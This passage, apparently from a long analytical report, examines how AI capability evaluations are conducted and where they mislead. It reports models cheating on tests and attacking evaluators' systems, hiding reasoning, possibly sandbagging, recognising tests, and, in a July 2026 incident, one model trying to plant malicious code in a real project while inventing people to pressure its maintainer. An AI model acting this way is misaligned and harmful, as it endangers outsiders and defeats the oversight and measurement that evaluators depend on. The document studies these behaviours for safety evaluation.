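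Those models are now two years old, and the test's conditions favor AI more than those of real research would. Each problem has a fixed goal and a score that the agent can check as it works. A researcher often has to decide which problem is worth solving, and may wait weeks to learn whether the choice was good.

In 2025, METR ran a randomised trial to test whether AI tools sped up real work. Sixteen experienced programmers supplied 246 tasks from open-source projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI, which usually meant the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

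The programmers had expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%. METR measured the slowdown using early 2025 tools and programmers who knew their projects unusually well, so it is a poor guide to the effect of AI in late 2026. The programmers' mistaken beliefs are more relevant today than the slowdown, because companies still rely on their staff's impressions to judge how much AI is helping.

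METR repeated the experiment with newer tools in late 2025 and found signs of a speed-up. Programmers from the original trial took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, although both confidence intervals included no effect. But METR (2026) reported in February that AI had become so popular that a fair comparison was difficult. Some people refused to join a study that might make them work without AI, and others did not submit tasks they did not want to do without it. AI probably helps most with tasks like these, so the true speed-up was probably larger.

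A pilot from November 2026 avoids the problem by giving everyone AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants to either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had to make the same fine-tuning script run faster, and had eight hours of active human time to do it. People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people using Opus 4.6 reached in eight:

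speed-up = 8 / 4.4 ≈ 1.8

Because the pilot compares two models, it can't show how much either one helps compared with working without AI. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.5 times as fast as working without AI, Fable 5 would make them 2.7 times as fast, but the pilot did not measure Opus 4.6's speedup. It also used a single task with an easily measured result. A 1.8-fold reduction in the human attention a project needs may not make it finish 1.8 times sooner, because the person may still have to wait for the agent or for an experiment to run.

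### Surveys and code counts

METR also asks people how much they think AI helps them, though it doubts some of their answers. In a survey by METR (2026), 349 technical workers estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2, depending on how METR asked, and their speed by a median of 3. METR expects speed to rise more than value. For example, someone might use AI to make a chart in one hour instead of three, but may never have bothered to make that chart without AI.

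The same people estimated the effect on value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. Their answers were broadly consistent, but so were the estimates that programmers gave before and after the 2025 trial, which were wrong both times. METR's own staff reported lower figures, which is one of METR's tentative reasons for doubting the size of the effect.

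In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that the risks from automated AI research were low, and concluded that the evidence did not adequately support it. METR criticised the sample size, questions and framing of a staff survey that Anthropic had used. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of the work. This possibility limits the value of any test that only measures whether a model can replace a researcher.

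Records of people's output avoid the problem of mistaken impressions but have their own weaknesses. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each contributed eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, nevertheless argued that the figure implied a more than twofold increase in a researcher's output from coding agents alone. Kwa assumed that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Other METR staff disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

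A simple textbook model shows how eight times as much code could turn into a much smaller gain. Suppose researchers spend a fixed share of their time, s, on coding, and their output grows less and less as they add code without doing more of everything else:

increase in output = 8^s

If coding takes up a third of working time, an eightfold increase in code doubles output, because 8^(1/3) = 2. If half the new code is padding, the real increase is fourfold, and output rises by a factor of about 1.6. The estimate therefore depends on the quality of the code, which a count of lines doesn't measure.

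### Evaluations of new Claude models

METR's pre-release tests of new models have also come to rely less on task scores. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 in June, it chose 38 of its hardest software tasks, some of them about research and development. It hoped to find tasks that were clearly beyond the model and so quickly set an upper bound on its ability.

Mythos 5 generally did better than an early version of Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that every public model METR had tested had failed. It still sometimes misunderstood subtle instructions. On a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about how to measure success and which information to prioritise. METR could not set an upper bound with these tasks and said it would need to develop more hard ones.

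METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects that last several weeks. It based this on the mistakes it had seen, the trend from earlier models and a small amount of information from Anthropic. This argument is much weaker than one based on a clear failure, and METR said a more confident assessment would need more time, tests and information.

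By September, METR was using its own tests to supplement other evidence. Its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 relied mainly on trends from earlier models and on information from Anthropic (METR, 2026). That information included answers to a questionnaire, an interview with a staff member who tracks AI research ability, and the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, which METR drew on heavily.

METR's questions had changed too. In its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 later that month, METR (2026) tried to judge whether using the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. The second question is about the company's past rate of progress, which no score on a set of tasks can measure.

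METR used the same mix of evidence for Claude Mythos 5.2. One of its tests was Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a constrained version of a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. The task resembles real AI research more closely than most coding tests do, because new models improve partly through better training methods. But past winning entries are public, so a model may do well by combining techniques from its training data.

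METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results are easy to check, largely because of the model's strong result on this task and what Anthropic said in the questionnaire and interview. METR thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research, but was uncertain. It reached these views on 23 September, before finishing a much deeper study of Anthropic, and refers readers to that study for its broader understanding.

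### Tasks that need judgement

Mythos 5's misjudged priorities suggest a possible limit on how much AI can speed up research. Developers can train models to write working code by rewarding them when it passes tests. Rewarding a good choice of research direction is harder, because it may take months to learn whether the choice was good.

The capability update that Kinniment and colleagues published in November 2026 includes tasks meant to measure this kind of judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America, summarising an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that METR employees considered none of them useful. This second-hand account doesn't give the standard for "useful", which may have been high because the judges design evaluations for a living. The result is reasonable evidence that models are still weak at this part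 of research, but not that they can contribute nothing to it.

In another task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR had already used a similar set of rated arguments in its September tests of Claude models. Rating arguments is very different from an AI engineer's daily work, but it tests whether a model can recognise good reasoning when no program can check the answer.

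Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work. Scores on such work depend on the graders' taste, so they are less precise than pass rates on coding tasks. METR's main estimate of progress at Anthropic is based on work that is easier to score, so it doesn't reflect much of the models' weakness on open-ended work.

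### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Between August and October 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a team equal to about two and a half full-time staff interviewed around fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark results, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Some of the data covered unreleased models.

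The main measurement used AECI, Anthropic's version of the multi-benchmark Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the best scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they had risen between March 2024 and October 2025:

acceleration = points gained per year since October 2025 / points gained per year before

*dprkay's Shortform* (LessWrong, 2026) gives the recent trend as 29 points a year on the index. Dividing that by METR's estimate of 1.9 would put the earlier trend at about 15 points a year.

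| Basis of the estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, October 2026 | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |

METR's overall judgement applies only to well-specified tasks, and it also draws on evidence that Anthropic did not allow METR to publish. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarises the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, which METR did not measure. A model could improve twice as fast on coding problems with clear answers while improving more slowly on messy projects.

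The cause is harder to establish than the pace. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration at the time of the study, but called this highly uncertain. One way to interpret the guess is to divide the extra speed. If progress rose from 1 to 2 units a year and AI caused 0.8 of the increase, it would have been 1.2 without AI:

effect of AI = 2 / 1.2 ≈ 1.7

On that reading, AI made progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been.

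EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence about AI's role in the acceleration and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. Some answers in informal staff polls were as high as 12 times, but METR gave them little weight because respondents had not thought about them for long. METR was more confident in ruling out faster growth in training compute as a cause.

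METR also found that AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers saw "signs of life". People were still doing much of the work, so the acceleration does not mean that AI was improving itself without them. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

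### Other explanations for the faster progress

METR gives two possible explanations for the lower estimate for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or other companies may have tuned their models more closely to benchmarks. In that case, their older scores would overstate what those models could do, and 1.9 could be closer to the truth than 1.4.

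In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong comment thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist challenges METR's report more directly, pointing out that leading models' scores on the Epoch index had already begun to rise about twice as fast in 2024. That acceleration came mostly from OpenAI and began around the time the company introduced models trained to reason at length. Anthropic's scores show no such change until late 2025. Each company's progress therefore roughly doubled in speed once, and nobody attributed OpenAI's earlier change to coding agents, which were still too weak. Perhaps Anthropic was just late to benefit from large-scale training in reasoning.

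METR partly agrees, because it thinks factors other than AI assistance probably contributed to the late 2025 gains. But Anthropic released a model with extended reasoning in February 2025, so any such delay would have to come from how long the company took to expand the training, not from missing the idea. A one-off improvement in training would leave progress fast but steady, while increasingly useful AI assistance should make it keep accelerating. A year of sparse data is probably not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

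Much of the change may instead have come from a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that one could argue this from public models alone, but says the results from unreleased models make it untenable. dprkay fits a jump at Mythos followed by a trend about 1.63 times as steep as before. If that fit is right, progress has still accelerated, but part of the gain since October 2025 would not repeat.

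A problem with the benchmarks could also have inflated METR's estimate. METR warned that models may fit the benchmarks too closely, and that many of Anthropic's were becoming saturated. It also said that Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary rate look fast. But METR thought it might have underestimated the acceleration if full automation was closer than it appeared.

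Studies of ordinary work give another reason for caution. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI met the standard expected of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on the Epoch index. Naam points out that OpenAI's measure of task length on its own internal work grew much more slowly between June and October than influential forecasts predicted. Both results are consistent with METR's statement that the link between its benchmark measure and wider ability was uncertain. They suggest that a doubling on the index may bring a smaller improvement in a company's ability to do research.

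### How close is this to a danger threshold?

Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's, although its public statements made it look lower. In August 2026 the company said that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two. It adds that Anthropic thought a higher figure was plausible, but that its estimate was more likely too high than too low. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speedup factor of 1.97.

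In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that its models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed its early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy.

A doubling is far below the tenfold speed-up that METR used as its threshold when it assessed GPT-5 in 2025. But that threshold was about how fast researchers work, while the new estimate is about how fast models improve. Researchers could become much faster without models improving at the same rate, for example if they had to wait for computing power to run their experiments.

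## What can make a result misleading?

A model's success on a task shows that it has the ability being tested only if it did the task as intended. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) relies on this assumption when it says that success "conclusively establishes" the ability, so that each pass adds to a lower bound on what the model can do. If the model cheated or saw the solution in training, its score is too high. Scores are too low when a model refuses, sandbags or meets a broken task, or when testers put too little effort into elicitation. A model that recognises it is being tested may score too high or too low.

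### Passing without the skill

A model that saw a task's solution in training may pass without having the skill the task is meant to measure. Testers keep tasks private to prevent this, and they can compare scores on public and private tasks to look for signs of it. A gap between the two, like the one METR found for Claude Opus 4.6, suggests this problem but doesn't prove it, because the public tasks may also differ in subject or difficulty.

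Cheating has recently caused more trouble. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines it as going outside a task's scope, or breaking its rules, to reach the goal by a shortcut the task should not permit. A model can cheat in this sense without meaning to deceive anyone. In a hacking test, the model is supposed to break into something, so AISI sets a scope for each task that covers the machines the model may attack, and counts attacking any other machine as cheating.

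Successful cheating is some evidence of ability, because a model that breaks into the testers' own software has shown that it can hack something, and a criminal would ignore such rules too. But the model has not shown the skill that the task was built to measure. Many of the shortcuts also exist only in tests, since a real company's network, for example, has no scoring program to attack.

### The GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation

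When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release, it detected more cheating than it had with any other public model on the same kind of scaffold. In some runs, the model obtained information about hidden tests or the expected answer. The estimate of its 50% time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted those runs.

| How METR counts a detected attempt to cheat | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
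|---|---|---|
| As a failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and the upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. Estimates can vary this much because METR's suite has few very long tasks. Suppose the model's curve had a steepness of 0.6, as METR's figures for Opus 4.6 imply. A horizon of 11.3 hours would then mean passing 45% of 16-hour tasks, and one of 270 hours would mean passing 84%. Reversing the verdict on about four in ten attempts at the longest tasks could therefore move the horizon from one figure to the other.

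All three ways of handling runs in which a model cheated can distort its estimated time horizon. Counting these runs as failures makes the horizon too short if the model could have solved some of the tasks without cheating. Counting them as successes treats a shortcut as proof of skill. Discarding them left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. A model may well cheat most on the tasks it finds hardest, in which case the remaining tasks would be easier than the full set.

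METR did not consider any of the figures for GPT-5.6 a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that a reader who saw only the usual figure would have ranked the model about level with Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos.

METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models at software and research, and that it would not fully automate AI research. It relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. This is a reasonable fallback, but a trend is least useful for detecting a sudden jump in capability, which is the most important thing for a dangerous-capability evaluation to catch.

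OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that relied on confidential information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### How common is cheating?

AISI looked for cheating in its own hacking tests, in which nobody had prompted the models to cheat. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives the rates for five models, with 475 runs each.

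| Model | Runs with attempted cheating | Approximate number of runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 67 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | 60 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | 43 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% | 37 |

If the runs are independent, each rate has a margin of error of about two and a half to three percentage points from chance alone. The order of the three OpenAI models therefore means little, but the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is probably real. The true margins are likely to be wider, because a task that triggers the measured behaviour in a model once may trigger it every time.

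AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less often, and concluded that a developer's training methods strongly influence how often a model cheats. METR says the prompt and the exact wording of the task can also affect this. A model's cheating rate in one test suite is therefore a poor guide to its rate in another.

These figures include failed attempts. If AISI detected every attempt by Mythos Preview, the model's pass rate would have been at most 7.8 points too high, even if all the attempts had worked and been scored as passes. That is a modest error for an average over many tasks. METR's error was much larger because a time horizon can depend on a few long tasks.

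In one episode, AISI accidentally made a task impossible, and the model tried so persistently to cheat that it attempted to get into AISI's evaluation systems and set off a security alert. It did no damage, but AISI says the attempt could have succeeded against less secure systems. Broken tasks usually lower a score because even capable models fail them, but here an undetected shortcut would have raised the score by making an impossible task count as a pass.

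### What transcripts reveal

Testers find most cheating by reading transcripts, which record an agent's reasoning, its commands and their output. AISI used a language model as a monitor to label suspicious actions in each run. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated how much cheating it missed by testing it on cases that people had already found. Because the monitor misses some cheating, AISI treats the measured rates as lower bounds.

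AISI also has people read transcripts from every capability evaluation it publishes, to check that cheating has not inflated the result. It says that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated successfully in those results. However, the monitor and the readers could both have missed some cheating.

The same reading can correct scores that are too low by exposing a missing tool or a fault in the task. Software now does part of this reading. CAISI, the American testing body, built an AI tool to search its past evaluations for cheating. AISI has released two open-source tools, Inspect Scout and Transect. Transect helps evaluators follow an agent's work, choose what to examine closely and check their interpretation against the transcript.

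An agent's own account of its actions is much less reliable than the record of its commands. When AISI asked models about their cheating, they described it as wrong less than half the time, though some may have misunderstood the rules. Models also often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning. Opus 4.7, which adjusts how much reasoning it writes, rarely wrote any for the cheating action. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

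AISI warns that checking for cheating delays its results, and that faster releases may pressure testers to check less.

### Sandbagging and other misleading failures

Refusals and broken tasks tend to leave evidence in the transcript, such as an apology or an error message, and testers can often fix the cause. Sandbagging is harder to find because a deliberate mistake can look exactly like an accidental one.

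Sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, is a greater threat to dangerous-capability evaluations than to general benchmarks. Developers want high benchmark scores to advertise, so they have a strong reason to investigate a model that does worse than expected. They have less reason to question a low score on a dangerous-capability evaluation, because it makes release easier. A model could also hold back only on dangerous subjects, in which case its general benchmark scores would look normal. Sandbagging particularly undermines arguments that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous capability, since they depend on its failures being real.

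Testers can measure how often models cheat because cheating is visible in the record, but they can't count sandbagging the same way. One approach is an auditing game, in which one team prepares models that may be hiding their abilities and another team tries to work out which ones are. The first team knows the answer, so the second team's conclusions can be checked. AISI published a study in December 2025 that used such a game to evaluate ten methods of detecting sandbagging. A method that works on deliberately prepared models may still fail on one that learned to hide its abilities in ordinary training.

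The evidence that real models rarely sandbag is indirect. In recent tests, the most common fault has been models breaking rules to raise their scores, and a model that does this is unlikely to fail on purpose at the same tasks. This evidence is weaker for subjects that models have learned to avoid. In RepliBench, for example, some models skipped steps that seemed unethical.

METR was also reassured by how visible GPT-5.6 Sol's faults were. OpenAI had noticed the model cheating and concealing things during internal use, and had told METR about these incidents. OpenAI had also avoided training the model's written reasoning to look good, since such training might have taught the model to hide its intentions. METR thought that more worrying tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking, would probably have been noticed in the same way.

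The difficulty with this argument is that it makes bad behaviour partly reassuring. METR would be more worried by a future model with far fewer visible faults, since that model might have learned to evade detection. METR accepts that an ordinary pre-release test cannot settle whether a model is doing this, and that testers would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to find out. For now, testers have fair grounds to think that widespread sandbagging is rare, but they have not measured it.

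### The July 2026 incident

A hacking test at AISI went more seriously wrong between 25 and 28 July 2026. The institute was comparing an existing cyber range with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of those runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations.

In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. A human reviewer rejected the code. On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving the test systems, and the institute stopped every run within an hour of the alert. The institute found no resulting real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

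Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none in a total of 44 runs. Mythos 5's nine runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions in public that later agents found and used. The 21% is therefore a rough figure, and it applies to unusual conditions.

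AISI had given the agents open internet access to download tools, as a human attacker would, so they had not escaped from anything. It had also switched off the developers' misuse filters and had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. The mistake can't fully explain the behaviour, because agents did the same in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI admits that it had judged open access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved.

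### When a model recognises a test

Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas" and wrote that they were simulated. If it had good reason to believe this, the incident would be weak evidence about how it treats real people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this explanation at AISI. They restarted the model partway through the attack, with a simulated internet, and edited its summary of earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was real.

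After about four such additions, Mythos 5, when asked directly, said more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But even with 16 additions, it continued the attack every time. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". When they asked the model whether the maintainer was real, its invalid arguments always favoured a simulation, which would let it carry on. They suspect that training had favoured completing tasks, but they couldn't check because they had no access to the training data. Relying on transcripts has another weakness, because a monitor that trusts a model's written justification may approve a harmful action. The researchers report that Anthropic's own monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in a separate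 incident for this reason.

They then put eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 1% or less, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did.

These rates could be too high or too low because models sometimes recognised the test. GPT-6 Astra wrote, correctly, that its tool results were fabricated in 89% of its runs. If it acted more freely because it thought nobody could be hurt, 32% is too high an estimate for the real internet. A model that suspects its good behaviour is being tested may instead act more carefully, which would make its rate too low. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in such a test in only 2% of runs, while the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore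 can't tell whether the newer models behave better or are just better at spotting the test.

GPT-5.5's result of zero could be misleading in a different way. When the model held back, the main reason it gave in its written reasoning was a practical obstacle rather than the harm or the rules, so it might attack if attacking were easier.

Testers can't rely only on mentions of testing in a model's reasoning, because a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified it as a test of alignment 45% of the time, although the question may have prompted some of those answers. Transformer reports that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI cautioned that the newer model might be noticing tests without writing that down.

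Realistic test material helps to some extent. OpenAI takes real requests that were sent to an earlier model and has the new model respond to them. On coding tasks from its own employees, it found that GPT-5.6 Sol did something a reasonable user would strongly object to in about one task in 400. This method is better for testing everyday misbehaviour than for testing how a model handles dangerous requests, which are rare in ordinary use. Disguising a test environment is also difficult. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent inside one of its isolated systems had worked out the institute's name and part of its research history, despite initial countermeasures.

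Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model describes everything in the test as unreal. Mythos 5 had also described real people as unreal.

### What AISI changed

After the incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its evaluation work that week. It had tightened internet access, begun monitoring evaluations as they run, and reassessed the design of the tests and their environments. The National Cyber Security Centre supported the work. Muncaster (2026) reports in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that the centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, had warned in August that detection after the event would not be enough.

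Testers now have to justify internet access for each evaluation instead of granting it by default. AISI also planned extra checks that every task has correct instructions and can be solved in the intended way. Those checks should reduce false failures and make models less likely to cheat. AISI has been sharing its transcripts with METR for an independent review.

The internet restrictions may cause agents to score lower than they would in a real attack. They also make scores from before and after the change harder to compare, because a lower score might reflect the missing internet connection instead of a weaker model.

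## Do the results add anything to general benchmark scores?

Dangerous-capability evaluations are slow and expensive. AISI took five months to build Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range. General benchmark scores are cheaper, and developers often publish them on the day a model comes out. If those scores predict dangerous abilities well enough, testers could save much of their effort.

One reason to doubt that the results add much is that models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models, using a rank correlation that is 1 when two benchmarks give the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73 across all pairs of benchmarks, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A mathematics score therefore typically predicts the order of models on a coding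 test almost as well as another coding score does.

These correlations probably make general scores look more useful than they are. New models beat old ones at nearly everything, so two benchmarks that cover many years of models will correlate even if they rank this year's models differently. Epoch AI gives the same warning. Some pairs of benchmarks also had only a few models in common.

*Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) found a similar problem: scores on many safety benchmarks rose with general ability, which would let a developer present an ordinary improvement as progress on safety. On WMDP, the public test of hazardous knowledge, the same pattern is a concern because more capable models knew more that could help an attacker. Those models are now old, and a general score should predict factual knowledge better than it predicts other abilities.

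### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) merges scores from many benchmarks into one number per model. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability, C, and the benchmark's difficulty, D:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty, and α is the steepness of the curve. METR uses the same kind of S-shaped curve for time horizons.

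Few models are tested on every benchmark, so Epoch AI estimates all the values together. Suppose α is 1 for both an easy test and a hard one. Model A scores 88% on the easy test, which puts it 2 units above that test's difficulty. Model B scores 50% on the hard test, which puts it level with that test's difficulty. Model C scores 95% on the easy test and 27% on the hard one, which puts it 3 units above the easy test's difficulty and 1 unit below the hard test's. A is therefore 1 unit below C, and B is 1 unit above C. This puts B 2 units ahead of A, even though they took different tests and B scored lower.

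Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results for each model. It sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, with no maximum. The highest score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024.

The size of a point on the index depends on the shape of the assumed curve. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) compares the index to IQ, which is useful for ranking people but gives no natural unit of intelligence. Other curves can fit the benchmark data equally well, and they would change some of the gaps between models but not the broad picture. The index is therefore better evidence that one model is ahead of another than of how far ahead it is.

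### What the index predicts

The index is closely related to METR's time horizon. Aigazine reports that when Epoch AI used the index to predict time horizons in late 2025, it accounted for 92% of the variation between models. The prediction for Claude Opus 4.5 was about 2.6 hours, which is about half METR's own estimate of 5 hours 20 minutes and just below METR's confidence interval. Predictions from the index can therefore be off by a factor of two for a new model, even though the overall relationship is strong.

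When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon. That relationship seems to have held up fairly well. If the index rises by 14 points a year and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, each doubling now corresponds to about 4.2 points. Epoch AI also found that both measures began to rise faster when reasoning models arrived.

Lewis doubts that this agreement is independent confirmation. A time horizon is close to a mathematical transformation of a model's total score on METR's tasks, and people tend to design benchmarks that can separate the models available at the time. If Lewis is right, the horizon by itself adds little to a general index for ranking models by capability. METR's work still adds a unit that people can relate to a threat model, and transcripts that show how a model succeeded or failed.

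General progress is a better guide to how fast an ability will improve than to its present level. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found exponential or slightly faster growth in every field it examined. But in March 2025, the time horizon for operating a computer through web pages and screenshots was about 50 times shorter than in other fields. It was doubling at a similar rate, about two years behind. Models have since become much better at using computers, but a dangerous ability could similarly be ahead of or behind the general trend.

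AI models' hacking ability moved ahead of its own trend in spring 2026. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, including AISI's tasks and two of its cyber ranges, into a separate index called the Cyber-ECI. On this index, Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (1 to 5). The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues instead that today's cyber abilities follow a long-standing trend and were not an unexpected jump. Epoch AI's intervals are consistent with a small jump, but they exclude zero.

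A general index did show that Mythos Preview was unusually capable, but it could not show that attacks on company networks were among the things that had improved. Anthropic has its own version of the ECI that includes private benchmarks. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz describes its results as a remarkably clear trend until Mythos rose above it, and attributes the rise to Mythos being a larger model, which should help with almost everything.

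AISI's results on The Last Ones, its 32-step simulated attack, allow a more direct check. The table matches three open-weight models with Claude models that got about as far or further, and lists each model's index score from Epoch AI.

| Open-weight model | ECI | Claude model | ECI | Progress in The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 149.2 | Sonnet 4.5 | 146.9 | Claude got further |
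| GLM-5.2 | 152.0 | Opus 4.5 | 150.0 | About the same |
| Kimi K3 | 157.3 | Opus 4.6 | 155.0 | About the same |

The index matches the range results quite well. Kimi K3 got further than GLM-5.2, as their index scores would suggest. But each open-weight model scores at least 2 points higher on the index than a Claude model that did as well or better on the range. Three pairs are too few to establish a pattern, and 2 points is within the margin of error for a single model. Still, Epoch AI has some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively to benchmarks, which would produce this kind of gap. If the gap is real, someone who relied on the index would slightly overestimate how well these models can hack.

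### Two models four points apart

The best evidence for dedicated tests comes from two OpenAI models. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that when GPT-6 Astra launched in September 2026, Epoch AI gave it a general score of 166 points and GPT-5.6 Sol 162. A four-point gain usually takes between three and four months. On Zero Energy, a dedicated test, Astra succeeded in all 11 completed runs, while Sol succeeded in none of its runs.

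Nobody could have confidently predicted that result from the index. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Sol is nearly 6 points wide. If Astra's is similar and the errors are independent, the gap between the two models is 4 points, give or take about 4. The gap also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Artificial Analysis (2026), which uses a different general index, put the two models level at Astra's launch. Less than three weeks later, the comparisons in its review of GPT-6.1 Sol implied that Astra was 6 points ahead.

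The range may exaggerate the difference between Astra and Sol. An attack counts as complete only if every necessary step works, so a small improvement at each step can turn regular failure into regular success. If this explains the whole result, Astra may be only slightly better at hacking than Sol.

A rough calculation suggests that the pass mark is only part of the explanation. OpenAI tested both models on ExploitGym, where a model has to turn known software flaws into working exploits. Sol succeeded 30.3% of the time and Astra 42.4%, which means that the odds of success rose by a factor of about 1.7:

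(0.424 / 0.576) / (0.303 / 0.697) ≈ 1.7

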